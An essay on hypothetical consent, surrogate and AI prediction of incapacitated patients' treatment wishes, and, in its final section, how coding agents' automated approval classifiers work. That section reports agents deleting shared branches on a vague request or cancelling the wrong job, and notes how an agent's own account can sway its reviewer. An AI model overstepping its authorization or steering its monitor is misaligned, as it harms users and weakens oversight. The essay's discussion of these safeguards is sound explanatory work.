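An ambulance brings an unconscious woman to a hospital. She will die without surgery, and everything her family says suggests she would agree to it if she were awake, so the surgeon operates. Later that day, he is due to repair another woman's knee. Her scans also show a harmless lump on her thigh, and he decides to remove it while she is under anaesthetic. He has known her for years and is right that she would agree. He talks to her that morning but doesn't mention the lump.

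Both the unconscious woman and the knee patient would have said yes to their operations. That seems to go a long way towards justifying the unconscious woman's operation, but the knee patient can accept that she would have said yes and still complain. The obvious difference is that nobody could ask the unconscious woman, but that alone doesn't explain why her hypothetical answer should count for anything. *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* (Enoch, 2017) points out that a thirsty person without water isn't helped by the fact that there would have been water in other circumstances.

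### A contract that nobody made

The best-known objection to hypothetical consent comes from political philosophy. John Rawls imagined people choosing principles of justice for their society without knowing their own talents, tastes or convictions. He argued that they would choose cautiously, for instance by allowing inequalities in wealth only if these benefit the worst-off. In *The Original Position*, Dworkin (1973) grants for the sake of argument that they would, but writes that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all" and asks why it should matter to real people, who never agreed to it.

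Dworkin's main example is a poker game in which the players discover, in the middle of a hand, that the deck is one card short. One player wants to throw the hand in, but another refuses because he is about to win. Before the game, the second player would certainly have accepted a rule that such hands be thrown in, but he never did, so no agreement commits him to it. The first player can cite this hypothetical acceptance only to show that the rule is fair, which he could argue directly. And if the second player would have accepted the rule only because he was desperate to play, he can reply that he was lucky not to be asked before the game.

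When someone would have agreed also matters. Suppose the owner of a painting would have sold it for $100 on Monday but learns on Tuesday that it is valuable. It would be unfair for a court to make her sell it for $100 on Wednesday.

Dworkin makes an exception for a doctor who finds a man unconscious and bleeding. If the man would have agreed to a transfusion, that helps to justify giving him one, even if a later religious conversion leads him to condemn the doctor. Unlike the owner of the painting, he would have agreed at the time and in the circumstances in which the doctor acted, so he "has lost nothing by not being consulted". But this explanation applies too widely, because the knee patient would also have agreed at the time and in the circumstances. By the same reasoning she has lost nothing, so anyone who thinks she has a complaint needs to say what she lost.

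### Justifying without binding

Stark (2000), in *Hypothetical Consent and Justification*, accepts that hypothetical consent doesn't bind anyone. If a stranger weeds someone's garden uninvited and demands $25 because the owner would have agreed to pay it, the owner owes him nothing. But Stark argues that Rawls and similar theorists use hypothetical consent to show that certain principles are justified, which doesn't require it to bind. They need separate arguments to show that citizens must obey those principles or that the state may enforce them. Rawls, for instance, bases the duty to obey on a natural duty to support just institutions.

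Dworkin also objected that hypothetical agreement only draws attention to reasons that already exist. Stark replies that this reverses the order of explanation in theories like Rawls's, where principles are just because suitably idealised people would choose them. In a society whose members disagree about religion and morality, no single moral view can justify principles to everyone, so a theorist may need a standard based on hypothetical consent. Stark argues only that the appeal to hypothetical consent isn't empty, not that it is the best standard.

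On this view, hypothetical consent might help to justify a hospital's general rule of operating on unconscious patients in emergencies, but it can't replace a particular patient's agreement. Stark notes that surgery is voluntary only if the patient is willing, and having a good reason to undergo it isn't enough. The knee patient didn't object to losing the lump, but she had never been willing to have it removed that day, since nobody had raised the question.

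### Enoch's defence

Enoch asks whether hypothetical consent can ever do what actual consent does, which is to make an otherwise wrong action permissible. He starts from two objections. One is that consent is a power, and a power has its usual effect only when someone exercises it. The other is an argument that hypothetical consent never does any real work:

1. Suppose that operating on the unconscious woman is permissible because she would have consented.
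2. She would have consented because of other facts, such as that she wants to live and loves her family.
3. If one fact holds because of a second, and the second because of a third, then the first holds because of the third.
4. So the operation is permissible because she wants to live and loves her family.
5. So her hypothetical consent does no work in justifying it.

Enoch is willing to grant the first four steps but rejects the fifth. He compares hypothetical consent to solubility. A substance dissolves in water because of its physical structure, but several different structures could make it soluble. If a biological process requires only that the substance be soluble, solubility explains the process better than any one of those structures. The woman might similarly have agreed out of fear of death, love of her family, blind trust in doctors or a wish to finish a philosophy paper. If the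 surgeon may operate whatever her reason would have been, what matters is that she would have agreed. The reply is less convincing when the claim is that someone would have consented if she had been rational, because that may already be a claim about which reasons are good.

So far this shows only that hypothetical consent could matter. Enoch changes the example to show that it sometimes does. Suppose the unconscious woman needs a transfusion and is a committed Christian Scientist who would refuse one on religious grounds. Like any other unconscious patient, she can't consent or refuse, and she would benefit just as much, but giving her blood seems harder to justify.

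Suppose two unconscious patients would each refuse a transfusion, one because she is a Christian Scientist and the other because he is terrified of needles. Enoch thinks the doctor may treat the second patient, even though he would say "no" if asked. The Christian Scientist identifies with her wish to avoid a transfusion and wants to keep it, while the second patient may see his fear as an obstacle he would happily be rid of. The hypothetical question therefore has to be what a patient would say under conditions that bring out the wishes they endorse, and correctly predicting the words they would utter isn't enough.

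A person might also hypothetically consent to something that conflicts with their commitments. Enoch considers an unconscious Christian Scientist whose commitments count against a blood transfusion, but who, if awake, would have given in to the temptation to go on living and asked for one. Enoch says the right verdict isn't clear to him.

### Having the say and living by one's commitments

Enoch judges whether a hypothetical version of something will do by asking why people want the real thing. People want water to quench their thirst, which hypothetical water cannot do. They want control over consent because of the value of autonomy, which Enoch thinks includes both *non-alienation* (living by one's own deep commitments) and *sovereignty* (having the last word on matters that are one's own to decide).

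A person's sovereignty can be at stake even when none of their deep commitments are. Enoch imagines asking for the salt at dinner while his daughter, worried about his health, refuses to pass it. His life story doesn't depend on the salt, but if he insists, the decision is his, even if he would have decided differently under better conditions. Similarly, a dictatorship that governed in line with all its subjects' deep commitments would still be a dictatorship, because they would have no say.

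Hypothetical consent can serve non-alienation but not sovereignty. Treating someone as she would agree to be treated can respect her commitments, but she hasn't decided anything.

The unconscious woman can't decide for herself, so the main remaining concern is whether surgery fits her commitments, and her hypothetical consent shows that it does. The knee patient could have decided that morning. The surgeon predicted her answer correctly, so he didn't act against her values, and he wronged her less than if he had removed something she wanted to keep. But he made a decision that was hers to make, and Dworkin's explanation overlooks this loss.

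A weak point in this account is the idea that sovereignty matters less when someone is unconscious. The knee patient was also unconscious when the surgeon removed the lump. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a surgeon who uses a patient's anaesthesia to force an experimental procedure on her, which is a gross violation even though she can't decide anything at the time. A better explanation is that the emergency can't wait. If the surgeon does nothing, the unconscious woman dies, and she won't have chosen that either. The lump, by contrast, could have waited until the knee patient woke up.

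Smaller cases fit this explanation. Most people would think it fine to wake a sleeping stranger at a train's last stop with a gentle touch, since waiting for him to wake up and agree would defeat the purpose. Borrowing a book from an absent colleague is different, because the borrower can usually wait to ask. In an example Enoch takes from the philosopher Japa Pallikkathayil, the colleague would gladly lend the book if asked but would resent anyone taking it without asking. A borrower who took it after correctly predicting a yes would still be acting against the colleague's wishes.

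The Stanford Encyclopedia also objects that sovereignty doesn't explain which decisions belong to whom. A patient has no right to the next available donor organ, even if he insists on it. Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, comes close to conceding this when he says that being sovereign over something is almost the same as having the power to consent to it. His distinction therefore explains why a prediction can't replace a decision that belongs to someone, but other arguments are needed to show whose decision it is.

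### What an actual yes changes

Consent, unlike a report of a preference, changes what others may do, and people sometimes value this change for its own sake. In one of Renzo's examples, someone gives a friend permission to use a car as a sign of friendship, and the gesture succeeds even if the friend never drives it.

Consent can even go against preference. Renzo describes a father who sees on a security camera that his estranged son is about to take money from his car. The father doesn't want his son to become a thief, so he decides to let him take it. Presumably he would have preferred his son to leave the money alone, so even a perfect account of his preferences would give the wrong answer about what he permits. Renzo concedes that some would call this forgiveness rather than consent, and anyone who thinks consent requires communication has to reject his reading.

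A person can also attach conditions to her consent. Stark mentions someone who agrees to drive a friend to the airport if the friend's car is still at the garage. Her agreement is real even though the situation is hypothetical when she agrees. The knee patient might have agreed to have the lump removed as long as it didn't delay her going home. The surgeon could also try to predict her conditions, but she might have thought of them only after hearing what he proposed.

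She could also have changed her mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that a patient's refusal can make treatment impermissible even if she repeatedly agreed to it before. But a person can't object in time if she doesn't know that others are acting on a prediction that she would agree.

### When an actual yes is worth little

Philosophers call consent *valid* when it releases someone from a duty. The person consenting usually needs relevant information, the capacity to decide and freedom from illegitimate pressure. In *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding*, Dougherty (2020) describes three cases, each missing one of these conditions. A surgeon doesn't tell a man that removing his prostate will make him sterile, and the man signs the consent form, though he would have refused if he had known. A doctor gives a patient a sedative that makes people less concerned about risks, and the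 patient then agrees to an operation. An officer threatens an innocent protester with prison unless she joins a research study.

All three say yes, but only because the other party failed in a duty to put them in a good position to decide. Dougherty argues that someone who obtains consent this way can't use it as a justification.

Some missing information does not invalidate consent. Estlund (2005), in *Political Authority and the Tyranny of Non-Consent*, suggests that agreeing to lend a car may still count as consent if the borrower secretly plans to change the radio station, but arguably not if he has no driving licence. Dougherty similarly thinks that a doctor who withholds a fact irrelevant to the patient's decision is negligent but does not invalidate the patient's consent by doing so. To find out whether the fact was irrelevant, one has to ask what the patient would have said if the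 doctor had mentioned it. Hypothetical consent can therefore be useful evidence about whether actual consent is valid.

Patients regularly misunderstand basic facts that doctors have told them. If valid consent required full understanding, malpractice would be widespread. Some philosophers therefore hold that the doctor must disclose the risks, but that the patient need only understand roughly what the procedure is. Dougherty is more demanding. He thinks consent can also fail because the patient was in a poor position to decide, even if the doctor did everything possible to help. Taylor (2024), in *Informed Consent, Autonomy, False Beliefs, and Ignorance*, holds that a choice a patient makes in ignorance can be fully autonomous and still not amount to consent.

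Pressure can also come from the society someone lives in. Enoch's later paper discusses people who adapt their preferences to the few options they have. He argues that preferences shaped by injustice are less autonomous, which can weaken consent based on them. He criticises John Stuart Mill for treating women's voluntary participation in Mormon polygamy as enough to rule out state intervention, without asking how their preferences had formed.

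A good prediction may thus reflect someone's values better than her actual agreement does. If the knee patient had signed a form about the lump without reading it, a close friend's prediction might be a better guide than her signature to what she would choose after reading it. But the prediction wouldn't make her signature valid consent, because the patient still wouldn't have made an informed decision. The surgeon would have to explain the operation and ask her again.

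### Why an actual no prevails

On the usual view, as Estlund describes it, consent must meet certain conditions to have its effect, while non-consent doesn't have to meet any. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, a person's "no" to an intervention in their body often counts even when they lack the capacity or information to give a valid "yes".

A surgeon may not operate without the patient's valid consent, so the operation remains prohibited even if the patient's refusal is poorly informed. Refusing is nevertheless more than failing to consent. Caponetto's *The Pragmatic Structure of Refusal* analyses it as a negative reply to a request for permission, which only someone with authority over the matter can give.

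Suppose the surgeon had asked the knee patient about the lump, confident that she would agree, and she had said no. His prediction would then be false, and he could only fall back on another, such as that she would agree if she were calmer or better informed. That might be accurate, and it would be a good reason to talk to her again. But it concerns what she would decide in other circumstances, and she has already refused in the actual ones. Operating anyway would override her sovereignty, even if the operation suited her deeper commitments. Enoch finds this clearest in the case of sex, where no claim about what someone would have agreed to under other conditions can make up for her refusal.

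A refusal does not need good reasons to be binding. In one of Estlund's examples, someone who has often borrowed a friend's car refuses to lend his own, although he isn't using it. He is wrong to refuse, but the friend is still not permitted to take the car.

Yet Estlund also suggests that wrongdoing can invalidate a refusal, just as coercion can invalidate consent. He imagines a flight attendant organising help for the injured after a crash, who tells a passenger, Joe, to do as she says. Joe refuses. It would be strange if he escaped the duty to obey just by being despicable, so Estlund concludes that he is under her authority as if he had agreed. Similarly, a roommate who never lets the other play music eventually loses the power to forbid it.

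Estlund calls this *normative consent*. It depends on whether Joe ought to have agreed, which may differ from whether he would have, so it doesn't support acting on predictions. Estlund also tentatively suggests that a wrongful refusal may still be binding when ignoring it would let others interfere with someone's body or property, as surgery clearly does.

A mistake about the facts is a more serious exception. In an example that Enoch bases loosely on Mill, a man is about to step onto a bridge without knowing that it is unstable. He doesn't speak the language of the person trying to warn him, and an interpreter will take too long to arrive. Holding him back seems permissible even though he objects, because he would change his plans if he knew.

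The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a patient who refuses safe, urgent surgery because he has misunderstood a simple medical fact. Without the surgery he will have a moderate disability, and there is no time to convince him. Medical practice still forbids strapping him down and operating, though some philosophers have defended forced treatment in somewhat similar cases. The man at the bridge has more to lose, and holding someone's arm is much less invasive than surgery. Once he understands the danger, he can still cross if he wants to, while the patient can't undo the operation. A mistake is therefore a better reason to delay someone than to make an irreversible decision for him.

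Incapacity is probably the strongest exception, though it doesn't always affect consent and refusal equally. Many jurisdictions allow adolescents to consent to medical treatment but allow others to override some of their refusals, for example of life-saving treatment. This looks incoherent if both decisions require the same competence. *Transitional paternalism* explains the asymmetry by proposing that adolescents share the power to permit treatment with others. A teenager's consent is then enough for treatment to go ahead, but her parents can still permit it if she refuses. Lawlor, in *Cake or Death*, warns that such debates often treat several asymmetries between consent and refusal as one.

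When an adult loses the capacity to decide, the usual rules are to follow instructions she gave earlier or to let someone else decide for her. The case of the unconscious Christian Scientist suggests that whoever decides should consider what she would have wanted as well as what would do her the most good. How accurately anyone can predict what she would have wanted is an empirical question.

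## Predicting the choices of incapacitated patients

When patients cannot make a medical decision, a relative, often the next of kin, usually has to predict what they would choose and decide for them as their *surrogate*. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* reports that at least 70% of deaths in American intensive care units follow a decision to withhold or withdraw life-sustaining treatment, and that only about 5% of patients can make that decision themselves.

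In many Western countries, if the patient left an *advance directive* (instructions she wrote while she could still decide), the surrogate must follow it. Otherwise the surrogate uses *substituted judgment*, choosing what the patient would have chosen. If he knows too little about her wishes to do that, he chooses what would be best for her.

*Paediatric Preference Prediction* explains that substituted judgment combines a factual question about what the patient would have decided with a moral claim that others should act on the answer. A better predictor helps only with the factual question. Still, the case for prediction is stronger here than in surveys or shopping assistants, because nobody can ask the patient and doing nothing is also a decision about her treatment.

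### How well surrogates predict

*How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) summarises 16 studies of surrogates' accuracy. Researchers asked people which treatments they would want in hypothetical situations, such as a coma after a major stroke, and separately asked their surrogates to predict the answers. Across 2,595 pairs and 151 scenarios, the surrogates were right about 68% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing on a yes-or-no question. *Promoting advance planning for health care and research among older adults* adds that the surrogates were right 79% of the time for decisions in the patient's current state of health but only 58% of the time for scenarios involving dementia.

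Surrogates can also be right just by naming the treatment nearly everyone wants. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, 200 patients imagined having a stroke and chose between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment. The surrogates predicted 96% of the choices correctly. But only five patients refused the drug, and the surrogates predicted just one of those refusals. Predicting that every patient would accept the drug would have been right 97.5% of the time.

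A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the surrogates had given the same number of "yes" answers but assigned them to patients at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In the stroke example, $p_o$ is 0.96 and $p_e$ is 0.951, so kappa is only 0.18. For the question of whether to join one type of clinical trial, kappa was −0.02. Any predictor can likewise have high accuracy but do little better than chance, and the patients it gets wrong may be the few who would have refused.

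It isn't clear how to make surrogates more accurate. Surrogates whom patients had chosen did no better than the next of kin whom the law would have appointed. Discussing the patient's wishes beforehand didn't help either in the studies that Shalowitz and colleagues reviewed, although *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* lists two small studies from the 1990s in which it did. According to *I Wish I Knew*, these discussions seem mainly to make surrogates less likely to say they don't know.

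Some surrogates may not be trying to predict what the patient would choose. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a study in which 78% of surrogates focused more on the patient's well-being than on her preferences. Surrogates' own values also seem to influence what they recommend for patients with dementia, according to Psychiatric News' *Personal Values Affect Decisions About Life-Sustaining Care for Older Patients* (2026). Several studies found doctors' predictions less accurate than surrogates'.

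### From the average patient to one patient

Shalowitz and colleagues compared surrogates with a simple rule that used no information about the individual. The rule, based on surveys of what Americans want in general, predicts that a patient wants life-saving treatment if she has at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and that she otherwise doesn't. In the scenarios that allowed a comparison, the rule was right in 78.5% of cases and the surrogates in 78.4%. Both figures are probably high because these scenarios were easier than most. The rule thus did as well as the surrogates, much as the average answer did as well as digital twins in predicting survey responses.

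In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler developed this idea into a formal proposal called the *Patient Preference Predictor*. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes the plan, in which a large survey would record people's age, religion, education, health, values and experiences, along with the treatments they would want in various situations. A statistical model would then use the answers of people similar to an incapacitated patient to estimate what she would want.

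Critics objected that even an accurate prediction of this kind would not respect the patient, because it would rest on what similar people want and not on her own reasons. In response, *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposed a personalised version, the *P4*, a language model fine-tuned on text by or about one patient, such as her emails, health records and answers to medical questionnaires. To provide more data, doctors could record their conversations with her, with permission, or she could play a game that makes her choose between options such as a longer life and a more independent one.

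Earp and colleagues give the example of S, a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state after a cardiac arrest. She left no directive, and her husband and parents strongly disagree about whether she would want tube feeding to continue. The population model might predict that most young women like her would not want it. A P4 might predict from S's own writing that she probably would. It could also estimate how sure she would be, and how much say she would want her family to have.

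### Tests of the predictors

In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), Starke and colleagues built the first machine-learning version of the population predictor. They used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. One model used only demographic facts, another used information a hospital would probably have on file, and a third also used details about the person's preferences. The best model was 70.6% accurate, and all three were more accurate than the participants' partners.

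That comparison is more informative than the 70.6% itself because the partners were predicting the same people's answers to the same question. But it covers only one decision, on which many people have a settled view. It also provides little evidence about the P4, since none of the three models was a language model trained on a person's own writing.

A language model reached almost the same accuracy in a different kind of test. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues asked GPT-4 to predict patients' choices between two cancer treatments that differed in expected survival, the chance of living for a long time, limits on health, and cost. After seeing 28 of a patient's choices, GPT-4 predicted 20 others with 70.5% accuracy. Its accuracy was 53% with five examples, hardly better than chance, and 64% with ten.

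The 50 patients in this test were synthetic, and the researchers had generated their choices from the answers of real people with a history of cancer. In *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, the same team acknowledges that the 70% came from data in which preferences were very similar, and that it is still unclear whether language models can predict how individuals differ. GPT-4 may therefore have learned the trade-offs a typical patient makes, which the population predictor is also meant to capture.

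Since then, developers have started collecting the relevant choices directly from people. The P4 under development at the National University of Singapore learns a person's priorities from structured scenarios, according to NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*.

A small test of the P4 could show that the method is workable, but not that it beats surrogates in general. Suppose it predicted the choices of 12 patients with 80% accuracy on average. If its accuracy varied between patients with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 70% to 90%. The result also wouldn't be directly comparable with the surrogates' 68% accuracy, which comes from other people and other questions. And a group of 12 would include hardly anyone with rare wishes, such as a refusal of blood.

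In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) also cite the 85% accuracy of Park and colleagues' interview agents, and write that a P4 this accurate would be much better than most surrogates. But the 85% is relative to how consistently people repeated their own answers. The agents matched only about 69% of the actual answers, so the figure doesn't show that a P4 would beat surrogates.

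A personalized patient preference predictor (P4) can be useful without being more accurate than surrogates if families and doctors treat it as one source of evidence among several, as Earp and colleagues propose. Suppose a surrogate and a P4 are each right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and their errors are unrelated. Both will be right in 49% of cases and both wrong in 9%, so when they agree, they will be right about 84% of the time (0.49/0.58). In the other 42% of cases they will disagree, and the family will know that the answer is uncertain. In practice the gain would be smaller, because both will tend to be wrong about the same unusual patients.

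### Marchegiani's dilemma

In *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (2026), the philosopher Beatrice Marchegiani argues that better accuracy wouldn't make P4s worth using. She imagines Alice, who is unconscious after a car crash and would be paralysed for life if she survived. A month earlier, Alice told a close friend in a long online chat that she could think of nothing worse than being paralysed, brain-damaged and dependent on a machine. A P4 trained on her messages might correctly predict that she wouldn't want life support, but her family would learn more from the chat itself, because they could see when she wrote it, to whom, and whether she was serious.

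If Alice had never written anything relevant, the P4 would still produce an answer. It would draw on patterns in the underlying model's general training text, so it would in effect be a population predictor that looks like a personal one. Nobody could tell this answer apart from one based on Alice's messages, especially if the model imitated her voice.

Marchegiani proposes a search tool instead. It would find Alice's relevant statements and show them word for word, with dates and sources, sorted by whether they favour or oppose treatment. An email saying she wouldn't want to live attached to machines might appear next to a message saying she didn't want to leave her children alone. Her family and doctors would weigh the statements.

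This is a strong argument against a P4 that gives only a verdict. But Marchegiani assumes that evidence is either clear enough to read directly or absent, when much of it falls in between. Park and colleagues' interviews, for example, often gave some basis for inferring answers the person never stated. Many weak clues about how Alice valued independence might together support a prediction that no single message would.

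Earp and colleagues reply that a P4's output could include reasons for its prediction, such as an email in which a patient wrote that he would never want to be kept alive like the recipient's father, who couldn't communicate after a stroke. Marchegiani answers that there is currently no reliable way to trace a fine-tuned model's output to particular messages. The family would therefore need to see the email to check that it exists. A sensible design would retrieve the messages first and then have a model explain what they suggest about the patient's preferences.

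Marchegiani admits that retrieval has its own privacy risks. A search of Alice's messages might show her family that she was having an affair. It would also expose what her friends had written to her in confidence.

### Changing preferences

In another version of the case, Alice belonged for most of her life to a church that considers withdrawing life support a sin. She recently told a friend that she was having doubts, but kept repeating the church's view to her family because she feared their judgment. Fine-tuning favours whatever appears most often, so a P4 would probably reflect the church's view. Earp and colleagues suggested giving important sources more weight in training, but this doesn't help when both views appear in private messages from the same period.

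This problem comes from fine-tuning without dates or context. A model given the messages in order might detect the change, but it would still have to infer whether Alice was more honest with her friend or with her family. A directive can also be out of date. Earp and colleagues point out that a P4 could include information from the patient's last weeks, when a surrogate may not have seen her.

Illness can change people, which makes predictions hard to check. A patient who recovers may give a different answer from the one she would have given before she fell ill. Earp and colleagues therefore recommend testing predictors on healthy people's answers to hypothetical scenarios and, where possible, on patients who are close to losing capacity.

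Earp and colleagues agree with the philosopher Ben Schwan that a P4 should identify the treatment that fits a patient's deeper values, even if she would have refused it out of a fear of needles. Enoch's account of hypothetical consent supports this aim, but the aim weakens tests that compare a P4's predictions with people's actual answers. When the two differ, the developer can always reply that the prediction fits the person's deeper values and her answer didn't.

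### Whether a prediction respects autonomy

In *It is not about autonomy* (2024), the ethicist Marco Annoni argues that following a P4 wouldn't respect the patient's autonomy even if it made no mistakes, because autonomy isn't a matter of receiving the "right" treatment. If satisfying presumed preferences were enough to respect autonomy, it should also be enough for patients who can decide. A doctor could then respect a competent patient's autonomy while secretly giving her a placebo, on the reasonable assumption that she would prefer it.

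Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025), in *Respecting formerly autonomous persons*, reply that the placebo case doesn't follow. A competent patient's own choice takes priority, and deceiving her undermines it. When she can no longer choose, others should look first to her directive and only then to values inferred from other evidence. Earp and colleagues also argue that Annoni's standard would count against widely accepted practices such as emergency treatment of unconscious patients.

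According to Marchegiani, Annoni answers that preferences count in this way only if the patient expressed them through a specific act of self-determination. A directive is such an act, but a habit or a remark in an email usually isn't. In Enoch's terms, Earp and colleagues are right that a prediction can help others treat a patient in line with her commitments, but Annoni is right that it doesn't give her the last word.

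The dispute affects what should happen when a prediction conflicts with a decision the patient made, but it hardly affects whether hospitals should develop such tools. In *Should artificial intelligence guide surrogate decisions in healthcare?* (2024), Annoni accepts that the tools could honour a patient's unique identity and relieve surrogates of some of their burden. In *AI preference prediction beyond substituted judgement* (2026), Weissglass, Zhou and colleagues would instead use them to improve judgments about a patient's best interests.

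### A written refusal in court

In June 1979, an ambulance took Georgette Malette to a Canadian hospital after a car accident. She was bleeding heavily, and the doctor, David Shulman, decided she needed a blood transfusion to survive. Malette was a Jehovah's Witness and carried a card refusing blood under any circumstances. Shulman knew about the card but gave her blood anyway, because he felt he couldn't rely on it when her life was at stake.

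Malette survived and sued Shulman. The trial court held that the card validly restricted his right to treat her (*Malette v. Shulman*, 1990). The Ontario Court of Appeal upheld the finding that he was liable for battery and the award of $20,000 in damages for mental distress. *Ruling Increases Rights of Patients* (1990), an article in the Jehovah's Witness magazine Awake!, quotes the court as saying that a doctor is no more free to disregard a patient's advance instructions than instructions given during the emergency.

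The court thus ranked a recorded refusal above a doctor's judgment of what would save the patient. No one had offered it a prediction of her wishes. Suppose a P4 had predicted from Malette's letters that she would accept blood if she were dying. The ruling would probably still count against acting on that prediction, because doing so would replace her written refusal with someone else's judgment about whether she would stand by it. A message from her telling her doctor that she no longer wanted to carry the card would be different, because she would have withdrawn the refusal herself.

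An article in Healthy Debate (2016) argues that doctors should set aside the cards on which Jehovah's Witnesses refuse blood transfusions. It alleges that the Witnesses' organisation misstates the risks and benefits of transfusions and encourages members to shun those who leave, and it points out that the court never considered this evidence. A card signed under such pressure is weaker evidence of what the patient wants. But to predict what she would choose without the pressure, someone must decide which influences to remove, and for a religious person these may be hard to separate from her own commitments. If she is conscious, the doctor can ask her in private, as the article also recommends.

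### Consenting to be predicted

A person can also decide in advance whether others may use a predictor. Shalowitz and colleagues suggested in 2007 that people could state in their directives whether they would rather have a surrogate or a population-based predictor decide. In *Beyond presumed autonomy* (2025), Diaz Milian and Bhattacharyya respond to Annoni by proposing a "P4-assisted living will". While people still have capacity, they would formally consent to using a P4 and then check that the resulting will matches their values. The two doctors think it would probably be inappropriate to hand decisions over to the model completely and without checks.

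This is actual consent, because the person does something that changes what others may do. It resembles appointing a surrogate, which people also do without knowing what the surrogate will decide. If S had authorised a P4, her doctors could say that she had chosen this method, not just that she would have agreed to it. But she would have consented to having her choices predicted, not to every treatment the model might recommend. The prediction could still be wrong, and it shouldn't override a refusal of treatment elsewhere in her directive.

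A P4 could also draft the advance directive, an idea that Earp and colleagues credit to Ballantyne and Style. The model would predict the person's answers, and she would correct and approve them. Each answer she approved would be her own decision, even though the model drafted it. But people tend to keep preselected options, so she might sign a prediction that she would not have written herself. She should consider at least the most serious choices before seeing the model's suggestions.

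To give valid consent, she would also need to know how often the predictor is wrong and what data it uses. She could exclude old social media posts, for example, or limit the P4 to decisions her directive doesn't cover. She can't consent for the friends whose messages are in her inbox.

Her family may want a say too. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of the 26 experienced surrogates interviewed supported using predictors. A major theme was that surrogates, not the patient's preferences, should determine how treatment decisions are made. Some also worried that hospitals might use predictors to deny expensive care. Earp and colleagues would normally use a P4 if the patient was known to want it, and otherwise let the family choose. In either case, people would remain responsible for the decision.

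The main practical difficulty is that many people never write a directive, and they may be just as unlikely to authorise a predictor. A tool that asks about realistic situations might help. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025), people tried an AI agent that learned their wishes from care scenarios. One participant said parents in their eighties found death too sensitive a subject, while another thought older people might talk to a robot as they would to a friend. A third, who often interpreted for her mother at medical appointments, hoped her mother could use the tool to record her own wishes, so that the daughter wouldn't have to feel guilty about making the wrong decision.

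Earp and colleagues would let a surrogate permit the use of data from patients like S, who left neither a directive nor an authorisation. S's husband could allow a P4 to read her emails, but the permission would come from him, not from her. Her family and doctors would still have to decide about her tube feeding, though the prediction could inform their decision.

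## Automated approval in coding agents

Until recently, coding agents asked the programmer for approval before each risky action. Claude Code and Codex can now have a second model decide instead. The programmer can usually answer for herself, unlike an incapacitated patient, whose relatives and doctors have to predict what she would choose.

### From permission prompts to a second model

A permission prompt shows the user a proposed command, and the agent waits for her to approve or reject it. Claude Code used to ask by default before running commands or changing files. Codex works inside a *sandbox*, a restricted area where it may read files, edit those in a chosen folder and run local commands. It has to ask before acting outside the sandbox, even to load a web page.

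In Claude Code's auto mode, the agent needs no approval to read and search files, which changes nothing, or to edit files inside the project folder, where the user can review the edits later. Most other actions, such as system commands and requests to outside services, go to the classifier. It first gives a quick yes or no without reasoning, and Anthropic instructs it to block when in doubt. If the quick answer is to block, the classifier evaluates the action again, reasoning step by step. In Anthropic's test on 10,000 actions from its employees' sessions, the quick check alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, while the full procedure blocked 0.4%.

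Trębacz and colleagues illustrate Codex's Auto-review with a typical set of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewing agent approved 713 of the other 720. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the seven rejections and stopped to ask the user after the other three. With manual approval, it would have interrupted the user 720 times.

OpenAI's Codex reviewer typically receives the user's messages, the agent's visible messages and the results of the agent's commands, according to the feature's documentation, *Auto-review*. It can check where the agent found the name of a file or job, but the agent's account of events may sway it. Anthropic's classifier receives neither the agent's messages nor the results, so it can't tell whether the agent looked up or invented a job number that the user never mentioned.

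After a rejection, both Claude Code and Codex tell the agent to find a safer way and not to work around the block. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, or ends the session if nobody is there to ask. Codex interrupts its work after three rejections in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews.

### How auto mode reads authorization

Under the rules of Anthropic's classifier, a user's request authorises what she asked for, but anything the agent chose by itself needs her explicit approval. "Can we fix this?" counts as a question, so it doesn't authorise a fix.

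In one of Anthropic's examples, taken from its log of real incidents, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". Branches are parallel versions of a project, and programmers often keep some on their own computers and others on a shared server. The agent listed the branches on the server and deleted those whose names matched a pattern. The user may have meant only the ones on her own computer. Auto mode should block this deletion because the request was vague and nobody could undo the result.

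In the "cancel my job" case, the user had clearly permitted the agent to cancel a job, but not the one it picked for having the most similar name. Both requests left something unspecified, and the agent guessed. Users want an agent to guess about many things, such as what to call a temporary file. The classifier is meant to catch guesses that could destroy something or interfere with other people's work.

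Authorization is harder to trace when an agent passes part of its task to a second agent. The second agent receives its instructions where a user's message would normally be, so a classifier that watched only that agent would treat all of its instructions as the user's wishes. Auto mode therefore also checks the instructions when the first agent hands them over, while it can still compare them with what the user wrote.

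An approval can also be too broad. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule that lets some system commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allow any Python program to run, which in practice allows almost anything. Trębacz and colleagues found the same kind of rule among OpenAI's staff. Auto mode ignores the broadest rules while it is on. Users did give permission when they wrote these rules, so Anthropic assumes that they didn't mean all of it. That assumption seems reasonable, since many users wrote the rules to stop the interruptions.

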